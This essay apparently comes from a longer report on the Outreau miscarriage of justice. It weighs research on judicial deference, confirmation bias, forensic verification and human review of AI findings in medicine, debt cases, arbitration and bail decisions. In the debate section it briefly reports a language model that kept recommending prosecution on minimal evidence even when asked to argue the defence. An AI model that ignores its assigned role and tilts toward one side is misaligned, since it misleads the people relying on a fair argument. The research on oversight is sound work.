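Most of the Outreau case resembled the experiments, since it depended on whether to believe Badaoui, Grenon and the children. The police confirmation that Martel had spent Mother's Day at a golf competition was much less ambiguous. If Barton is right, a judge who read it should have been able to weigh it properly. That makes it more likely that the judges never came across it, or saw it as a mistake about one date that did not undermine the rest of the accusation.

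Reviewers at Outreau also read minutes of interviews that someone else had conducted. *The Effect of Guilt Presumptions on the Perception of Suspect Interrogations* reports an experiment in which 141 participants read a transcript of a suspect's interrogation in an invented homicide case. Beforehand, 75 of them received a version of the case that pointed to his guilt, and the other 66 learned that someone else might have done it. Those who presumed guilt thought the interrogation was better conducted and overlooked its confrontational methods.

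Yet the same readers became less convinced of the suspect's guilt after reading the transcript. Readers who overlooked the interrogator's faults because they believed the suspect was guilty could still be swayed by his answers. This gives some reason to think that a reviewer at Douai who read the full transcript of a confrontation would have had more doubts afterwards, even if he saw nothing wrong with Burgaud's questions. However, the participants did not have to write a ruling or decide whether to uphold a colleague's order.

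Schünemann believed that judges also align themselves with the prosecutor's assessment. The best-known experiments on a prosecutor's influence, by the German psychologist Birte Englich and her colleagues, concern the length of a sentence. Participants were typically asked whether a proposed sentence was too high or too low before setting their own, and their answers moved towards the proposal. In work published in 2005, Englich found that this effect could disappear when participants did not have to make the comparison first. Real judges do not have to make it, so the influence may be weaker in court than in the laboratory. The experiments also tested the influence of a number, which works differently from an argument about guilt such as the prosecutor's reasons that Lacombe copied in full.

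### Ordering detention and then judging guilt

The Swedish research deals with a judge's own earlier decision. Moa Lidén, who trained in law and psychology, studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. According to her Uppsala University profile, her doctoral thesis included experiments with police officers, prosecutors and judges.

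In the experiment on detention, 64 Swedish judges each read eight scenarios. In some, they decided themselves whether to detain the suspect, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, both piece by piece and as a whole, and decided whether the defendant was guilty.

Judges who had ordered detention themselves rated both the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger than did judges who had inherited a colleague's detention order, and they were more likely to convict. Across the experiment, judges considered detained defendants less trustworthy. Changing the judge would not remove that influence, because the new judge still knows that the defendant is in jail.

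Comparing judges who chose detention with judges who inherited it may exaggerate the benefit of changing judges. Suppose that 100 judges read a scenario and 60 of them find the evidence strong. If they all decide for themselves, only those 60 order detention. When a colleague has already ordered it, all 100 inherit the case, including the 40 who find the evidence weak. The 60 would convict more often than the 100 even if ordering detention had changed nobody's mind. A fairer test would compare the verdicts of all the judges who made their own decision, whether they detained or released, with the verdicts of all those who inherited one.

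Marlière's rulings on Wiel in November 2002 and March 2003 are an Outreau example of a judge reviewing his own decision. But the Swedish judges decided on guilt from a short scenario, while Marlière was deciding on detention again, had a file of many volumes, and had to write an order that a higher court might read.

Lidén and her colleagues tried a second remedy on 80 law students. In half the conditions, students had to rate each piece of evidence separately before judging the whole, and in the others they gave only an overall judgment. Students who rated each piece considered the whole case weaker but were no less likely to convict. The researchers concluded that changing the judge was more promising than structuring the evaluation. That comparison is indirect, since one remedy was tested on judges and the other on students. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a more detailed form would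 have changed the outcome at Boulogne.

Students may also be a poor substitute for professionals. In *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (2019), Lidén, Gräns and Juslin found that Swedish prosecutors were reasonably balanced while deciding whether to charge a suspect, but leaned more towards guilt after pressing charges. When the suspect was under arrest, 60 law and psychology students leaned towards guilt at every stage.

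The prosecutors' shift therefore followed a decision of their own. But it may partly reflect their new task, because a prosecutor who has charged someone then has to prove the case. If judges behave like these prosecutors, a reviewer is most open to doubt before his first ruling on a suspect, and at Outreau he often had the least time for that ruling.

### The legal objection to changing judges

The European Court of Human Rights does not consider a trial judge biased merely because that judge earlier ruled on the suspect's detention, according to *Juiz das Garantias* (Pereira, 2020), a critique of Brazil's plan for a separate judge at the investigation stage. A judge who orders detention takes only a preliminary look at the evidence, while a trial judge decides whether it proves guilt. The court does object if the detention ruling already required a fairly clear view of the suspect's guilt,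 or if the trial judge was also the investigating judge in the same case.

On this reasoning, French detention judges should have been freer than most to change their minds, because none of the grounds for detention in article 144 concerned the strength of the evidence. But the European court was deciding when a defendant may legitimately fear bias, not measuring how jailing someone affects a judge's later opinion. The Swedish results give some reason to worry about that effect.

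Pereira adds that if an earlier ruling biases a trial judge, it must also bias the appeal judges who ruled on the same detention, so they too would have to step aside. He considers this absurd, but such bias seems to have been a real problem at Douai, where the chamber had already endorsed most of the detentions when it decided who should stand trial. Pereira trusts a series of reviews to correct the first judge's errors, but at Douai they did not.

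Cabral and Araújo argue the opposite, that a separate judge for the investigation stage would prevent dissonance at trial. As enacted in 2019, the Brazilian law also kept that judge's file from the trial judge, except for evidence that could not be gathered again. It therefore combined the change of judge that Lidén tested with the closed file that Schünemann recommended. But "prevent" is too strong, because a new judge can still form a hasty view from the first day's testimony.

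### Second checkers in forensic science

Fingerprint verification is much like an appeal. One examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print, and a colleague verifies the conclusion. The colleague usually knows what the first examiner decided, except in blind verification.

The FBI's treatment of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, made this difference famous. In 2004 an examiner matched his fingerprint to one found after the Madrid train bombings, and colleagues who knew of the match confirmed it. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail before the Spanish police identified another man. Knowing the first conclusion may have misled the colleagues, but the two prints were also unusually similar.

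Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim tested the verification stage of fingerprint comparison in a 2009 experiment, in which some participants were given another examiner's supposed conclusion. This information pulled novices towards wrong answers. Trained examiners who received it gave fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than those who did not. Knowing a colleague's answer seems to have made them more cautious, which a simple theory of deference would not predict. However, they knew they were taking part in a study, and caution may be harder in a laboratory with a backlog.

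In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues published the best evidence for independent checking, a test of 169 American fingerprint examiners. Each examiner compared about a hundred pairs of prints without seeing anyone else's answers. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of pairs from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5 per cent of pairs from the same person. A second examiner working independently would have caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions.

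There were only six false matches, so catching all of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ulery and colleagues also had no comparison group of verifiers who knew the first examiner's answer. Their results support a second, independent examination, but they do not show how much that knowledge would have reduced the second examiner's accuracy.

It is also much easier to hide a colleague's conclusion from a fingerprint examiner than from a judge, because a laboratory can hand over two images and nothing else. A clerk at Douai could have removed the earlier detention orders from the file, but the judges there would still have read minutes that Burgaud had influenced, so errors that came from the shared file would have remained.

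In *Confirmation Bias in Criminal Cases*, Lidén recommends independent review and linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which an examiner records a judgment of the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample or other information about the case. A detention judge could do the equivalent by reading the witnesses' first statements before those from the confrontations. That order might have made it easier to notice that Grenon's early account of Roselyne Godard did not fit her later one.

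### Real stakes and the cost of a fresh judge

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will go to jail, so they may be less careful than real judges. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) tested whether money would make people more objective. They assigned participants the role of prosecutor or defence counsel, then ended the role and asked them to predict the court's ruling. Although the participants expected a substantial payment for accuracy, their predictions still favoured the side they had represented. Engel and Glöckner attribute this to the way people fit evidence into one coherent story.

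This result makes it less likely that bias in such experiments comes only from a lack of effort. But paying participants for accuracy poorly reproduces a judge's incentives. The judges at Boulogne and Douai did not learn whether they had been right until years later, and meanwhile they had to keep working with the colleagues whose decisions they reviewed. These career ties could make deference stronger in a courthouse than in the laboratory, although the fear of jailing an innocent person could make it weaker.

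Workload matters more for the remedy, because a new judge has to read the file from the beginning. Lacombe refused a whole set of defence requests the day after he took over. None of the experiments tested a new judge with 28 volumes to read and no time, but Lacombe's example suggests that such a judge may depend on his predecessor more than someone who knows the file.

The number of available judges is another limit. Boulogne had only two detention judges, so neither could stay new to the case for long. If three appeal judges who had never ruled on Wiel had reviewed his detention every six months, at least twelve judges would have been needed before the first trial. The chamber at Douai had the equivalent of four and a half. Assigning one new judge to each review, with enough time to read the file, would have required only four.

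## Experiments in which people check an AI's conclusions

Researchers can plant a mistake in an AI's answer and count how many reviewers notice it. Most of the people they have tested are doctors. In the experiments closest to a courtroom, law students checked debt cases and members of the public judged fictional defendants. No judge in these experiments reviewed a criminal case file compiled by an AI.

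The reviewers caught some of the AI's mistakes and accepted many others. They still usually did better with the AI than without it, because it was right more often than they were.

### Measuring automation bias

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A high rate of agreement with an AI proves little by itself, as with the detention judges' approval rates. Researchers therefore often ask people to answer alone before showing them the AI's answer. They then measure how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second.

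Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well 46 dermatology physicians checked an AI's answers. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions with help from an AI that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The AI made some errors, none of them planted by the researchers. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64 per cent of the time, and those who had been right resisted wrong advice 65 per cent of the time. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

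Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and criticising its output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half the physicians the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. If the second group also scored 84.9 per cent on its three unaltered cases, it scored only about 62 per cent on the three with errors. Because every physician had access to the AI, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

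In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people who had worked in policing or law, including some judges. Many expressed doubts about algorithms, yet when they forecast reoffending, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. In decisions about warrants, they relied more on a facial recognition match than on an eyewitness. The survey did not test whether they noticed mistakes, and Kennedy and colleagues also cite a study in which an algorithm's advice had little effect on judges' decisions. Still, a judge's assurance that he does not simply follow the AI would be weak evidence, much like Rubantel's belief that detention judges did not merely follow others.

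### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

At Boulogne, the detention judge received the investigating judge's reasons before deciding. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's conclusion.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants each judged three invented criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all supported the same verdict. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases, but in the third it contradicted all the witnesses. One group first saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group did these steps in reverse order.

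| Share of participants who were right | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, own judgment with the rating off the screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong, after confirming or changing the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI right, own judgment in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

Judging first helped a great deal when the AI was wrong, but the benefit mostly disappeared once people saw its rating. The remaining gap, between 43 and 34 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Another 67 rejected it but chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In a detention case, that could be enough to keep a suspect in jail, because a judge who thinks he may be guilty has less reason to risk releasing him.

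A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had a similar result. Participants who had not yet seen the AI's mistake judged more accurately, but after seeing it, only about 30 per cent of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

The supposed AI was wrong in a third of the cases, which favours judging before seeing its answer. With a better AI, the order matters less. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, and those who first answered alone scored 82 per cent after seeing its analysis. The difference was not statistically significant. Those who started with the AI did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

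The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Physicians who had answered alone then pasted their answers into the AI, which was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI was not given the physician's answers, the lists overlapped completely in only 3 per cent. A court that used an AI as a second reader would therefore have to withhold the first judge's conclusion from it, as in blind fingerprint verification.

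Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, then using the AI to flag possible errors and sending disagreements to another person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping the two judgments separate. It compares AI advice to a person with a method in which the person and the AI judge independently and a human approves the final choice. The independent method was more accurate, even when the advice came with explanations, except where people did no better than chance.

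### The full file, the summary and the clock

When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, in which the court rules without hearing the debtor's side. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt files from this court, averaging about 55 pages, and up to ten minutes to review each case. Some students also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original page.

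The AI was right 87 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the requirement, and none of its mistakes had been planted. Students who used it were right 94 per cent of the time on average, against 88 per cent for students who worked without it, and needed about a quarter less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that students without it avoided.

Students with the AI caught defects at least as often as students without it. They rejected nine of 11 cases too defective for any judgment, compared with eight of 11 without the AI, and spotted 17 of 18 excessive claims, compared with 11 of 18. When checking for the most serious defects, they wrongly rejected 9 per cent of valid cases, compared with 18 per cent without the AI. The number of defective cases was small, but these results are evidence against the idea that an AI's recommendation always leads reviewers to approve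 a case without checking it.

The court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although six had such serious defects. Even the students without AI were far stricter than the court, but they had more than twice as much time, an explicit checklist and recent training on defective examples. Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered, but it suggests that a court could improve its reviews considerably without AI.

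None of these experiments compared people who had enough time with people who had too little. Worledge and colleagues expect a shorter time limit to stop unaided reviewers from checking thoroughly, which would make the AI more useful. A shorter limit might also make people depend on the AI more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. The Los Angeles experiment also had a default that the judges at Boulogne would have recognized. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

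An AI's summary seems to be a poor substitute for the documents. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The experiment did not test whether students noticed what a summary had left out. Even highlighting can only mark what is in the file, so it could not have revealed a question that Burgaud never dictated to his clerk.

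### Explanations and citations

An AI's explanation can expose a mistake, but earlier experiments mostly found that explanations made mistakes more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not prevent this. In another, written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because earlier research suggested that people rely less on wrong advice when an explanation points them to evidence they can check.

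Chanda and colleagues found that citations can also mislead. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Apparent support also helped when the AI was right, raising the adoption of its advice from 34 to 77 per cent. But the physicians rated the citations themselves, and those who had already accepted the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

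The kind of citation probably matters too. In Los Angeles the quotations came from the debtor's own case file, whereas the medical AI cited general literature, which can be accurate without applying to the patient.

Neither kind of citation shows what the AI has left out, so a reviewer who opens only the cited pages can miss it. Sylvie Karas's method of checking a colleague's decision had the same weakness.

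A reviewer's confidence is not a good guide to whether the AI is right, either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track whether it was right. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI switched on, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

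### An opposing argument

Beauvais wanted the judges at Douai to hear real arguments for and against release. AI researchers have tested a similar arrangement, called debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person decides. They compare it with an arrangement in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the person questions it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific developments. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Questioning a single AI made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). Debate therefore corrected more people than it misled, but more than four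 in ten were still wrong, and guessing would have produced 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3 per cent, when the researchers combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar gap on claims about COVID-19. People were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate, up from 63.2 per cent. When people heard from one AI instead, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. It fell most among those who began with mainstream scientific views, from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. The single AI also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

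These results support Beauvais's wish for a real contest, but the contest in the experiments was much fairer than the one at Douai. Both debaters had the same ability and space, and one of them always had the correct answer. At Douai, Wiel made most of his release requests without a lawyer's support.

An AI that argues for the defence may also be a weak opponent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that a language model kept recommending prosecution on minimal evidence, even when the researchers asked it to take the defence's side. Two copies of such a model would argue against each other, but both would lean towards prosecution.

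### When overriding the AI does harm

A reviewer who catches some of an AI's mistakes can still make the results worse. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. If a reviewer corrects two of those mistakes but also overturns four of the 95 correct answers, seven answers end up wrong instead of five.

Suppose the AI's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *w* of its right ones. Review helps only when *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). If the error rate is 5 per cent, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If it is one in three, as in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, the reviewer must be more than twice as likely to do so.

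Doctors often fail this test. The table includes a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The Los Angeles figures are averages over seven requirements. The AI's own score in the dermatology study was calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
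| Goh, Gallo and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 71% | 83% | 87% |
| Worledge and colleagues, debt cases | 88% | 94% | 93% |

In the first three experiments, the AI alone had the highest score, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues its lead over the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. The dermatologists would have done better on average by accepting every answer the AI gave. Only the law students did better than the AI, and only slightly, perhaps because they could quickly compare its claims with the page it quoted.

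*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI that was wrong in 120 of them. They kept a correct diagnosis in 4,327 readings and changed a wrong one to a correct one in 477. If the other 460 readings all ended wrong, then in at least 340 of them the AI gave the correct diagnosis and the pathologist did not accept it. Too little deference to the AI probably caused more wrong diagnoses than automation bias did.

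This is a serious objection to requiring a human to check every AI finding. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, whereas the French double look was meant above all to avoid jailing the innocent. A court using an AI could pursue the same aim by letting the human reviewer overturn its findings only in the suspect's favour. Some dangerous suspects would go free, but no reviewer could jail someone the AI had correctly cleared.

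Averages also don't show whether mistakes come in groups. When an AI is wrong in 5 per cent of unrelated cases, each mistake does limited damage. But if an AI had wrongly believed Badaoui, it would have been wrong about a dozen people at once, and its good record elsewhere would have given the reviewers a reason to trust it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of breast screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, an AI scored the mammograms for risk, and usually two radiologists read the highest-scoring ones and one radiologist read the rest.

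Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The other cancers were found between screenings and were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. In the interim results, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI.

Most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two, and the programme still found more cancers. The models of shared error would predict this result if the AI and the radiologists tended to miss different tumours. Likewise, a second judge with the same training and the same file may add less than a different kind of reader.

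An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, measured how often radiologists rejected an AI's mistakes, which the trial did not. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI had rated 50 mammograms. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

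These radiologists were misled even though they could see the images themselves. The researchers had made the supposed AI wrong far more often than a useful screening tool would be. A real screening programme that uses AI can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists are just as easily misled on the few images where the AI is wrong.

The Swedish radiologists, however, could look for a tumour anywhere in the mammogram, a record that neither the AI nor another radiologist had written. The judges at Douai had no such independent record and read minutes that Burgaud had dictated. If an AI questioned the witnesses and compiled the file itself, its human reviewers would be in the judges' position.

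Hospitals also discover many of their screening mistakes. Further tests show whether a suspicious image was a false alarm, and many missed cancers appear before the next appointment, so a hospital can count both and adjust its methods. A judge who wrongly refused to release Wiel got no such feedback, because nothing that happened while Wiel was in jail could show that he was innocent.

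## Human review of AI findings in courts and public agencies

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that handles disputes outside the courts, began offering a service in which an AI drafts the decision and a human arbitrator signs it. It had produced no decisions by March 2026. The figures on how often officials reject a machine's advice come from older systems, mainly a Spanish police tool for domestic violence cases and the risk scores that American judges consult before setting bail.

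### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles only construction disputes between two parties, with no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to a commentary on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown.

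The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect in February, set out the current procedure. Each side uploads its arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI then drafts an award, including any damages, with brief reasons. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

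*AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's public guide to the service, explains that before reviewing the draft, the arbitrator edits the AI's list of key issues and comments on its analysis of each one. It describes the tool as mainly an aid to analysis and summary. The rules describe the AI's role more openly, calling its output a "preliminary decision".

An arbitrator in an ordinary case might have to start with hundreds of pages of documents. In this service, the arbitrator starts with packaged summaries, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. The rules don't stop the arbitrator from reading the original evidence as well, but lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, writing on Mondaq, doubted that arbitrators could check the AI's work properly and still save the promised time. The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 per cent faster.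 It gave the same figure in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, so the figure comes from testing.

The association has not published how often arbitrators change the drafts. It told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human, but gave no number. That claim probably comes from testing too, because the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). It also leaves out the effect of the draft, since arbitrators may disagree less often after reading a finished draft than when they decide separately. The association could measure this by having arbitrators decide some cases before they see the draft.

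Outsiders cannot measure how much the arbitrator relies on the AI. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify about the case. In 2026 a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains nothing obviously made up. At the Douai appeal court, secret deliberations likewise kept outsiders from measuring how much the judges relied on the investigating judge's findings.

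The AI also selects its own reviewer from the association's roster, and the replacement if a party objects. Some of these reviewers helped build the system. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin recalls testing it during 2025 and coming to trust it, and the association now lists him among the service's arbitrators. A tester knows where the system tends to fail, but he may also be slower to doubt a tool he helped improve.

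### How often officials reject a machine's advice

A pre-trial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. It usually relies on a few facts, such as age and past convictions. It predicts behaviour rather than establishing what happened, so it is only loosely comparable to an AI fact-finder.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider such a score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges released about 29 per cent of defendants without requiring them to pay bail, compared with about 90 per cent if they had followed the recommendations. The judges changed their practice when the law took effect but gradually returned to their old habits.

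The Kentucky judges rejected a machine's recommendations to release people, while the judges at Boulogne and Douai accepted a colleague's view that people should stay in jail. Automation bias alone would predict the opposite. Both choices kept more people in jail than the reverse would have, so a judge's fear of releasing the wrong person may matter more than whether the advice comes from a person or a machine.

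*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent outperformed it, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked. These results depend partly on estimates, because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

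By contrast, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing the score made little overall difference to the decisions of a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers showed the judge the score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that following the score automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. So judges can be right to reject a score, but the override rate alone does not show when they are.

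Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System*, the audit group Eticas (2022) reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. They were allowed to raise the score but not to lower it.

Officers left some scores unchanged for women whose partners later killed them. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at low or negligible risk, according to a July 2024 *New York Times* investigation, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*. That figure does not show how many of the errors an attentive officer could have caught. Most women with low scores were not killed, and the review did not cover women whom the system helped to protect. Spain introduced a new version in 2025, so the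 95 per cent figure applies to the earlier one.

### What European law asks of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court or arbitrator research and interpret the facts or apply the law to them. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work and do not materially influence the decision. A court that bought an AI to summarise case files might claim this exemption, but a summary can influence the decision. The judges at Douai relied heavily on one colleague's summary of each file.

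Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system must be provided to its user in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

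These duties concern what the reviewer is able to do. Marlière would have met most of them in 2001. He understood how investigating judges worked, he knew of a flaw in Burgaud's confrontations, and he had the power to refuse detention. Article 14 does not require the reviewer to read the underlying evidence, and it sets no minimum time for the review.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty mainly on AI suppliers, because task design and working conditions also cause over-reliance. A supplier can put a warning on the screen but has no control over how much time a tired judge has to read the file. Awareness may not help much either, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when the advice contained errors.

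A stricter clause of article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from a face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The French double look did not keep its two judges' assessments separate in this way. The clause does not apply to an AI that assesses evidence for a court.

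Courts will not have to comply with the rules for this class of system until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. Some courts may have longer, because the 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line.

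### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies with this requirement. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by pointing to the human overseer.

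Green later gave one practical reason: the people checking an algorithm have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). He was talking about decisions to close Gmail accounts, but Beauvais said much the same about his chamber at Douai.

An institution might want a human to sign an AI's decision even if the signer changes nothing. In arbitration, for example, American courts might not enforce an award that no human had approved, legal scholar Schmitz told Bloomberg Government in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. A signature could therefore make an award enforceable even if the arbitrator had missed the AI's mistakes.

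Green's first step is too general, because people can oversee some systems. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of the AI's mistakes in debt cases. But their task was narrow and the answers were in the documents, so the result is weak evidence that people would catch an AI's mistakes about a child's accusation.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply instead that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating people with dignity, slowing a process down or giving someone to hold accountable. They want lawmakers to state which role the person has and to design the system around it. This is a good defence of having an arbitrator who listens to both sides, but it would not have helped Martel, who needed someone to notice his alibi that he had been playing golf.

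Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. An agency could cite the Los Angeles experiment under such a rule, so its result fits his proposal better than his criticism of human review. The proposal would be slow, and it depends on another layer of reviewers who might also approve what they receive. Meanwhile, the practice he criticised is spreading. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American policy on government AI.

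### Outreau compared with an AI fact-finder

Bridget McCormack, who leads the American Arbitration Association, told Feiner that criminal cases should always be decided in public courtrooms. Her service handles contracts, while the Outreau case depended on whether to believe Badaoui and the children. The comparison is therefore mostly an analogy with a system that a court might adopt later.

| Condition at Outreau | Effect of an AI fact-finder | Basis |
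|---|---|---|
| One author of the record | Worse if the AI gathers the evidence, better if the parties supply it | Analogy |
| Reviewers confined to that record | Left open | Arbitration rules and analogy |
| Volume | Left open | Analogy, with some laboratory data |
| No opposing party | Eased if both sides take part | Arbitration rules; laboratory data on debate |
| Shared responsibility | Depends on what the AI recommends | Data on bail decisions |
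| No feedback on errors | Eased for counting changes, not for learning the truth | Analogy |

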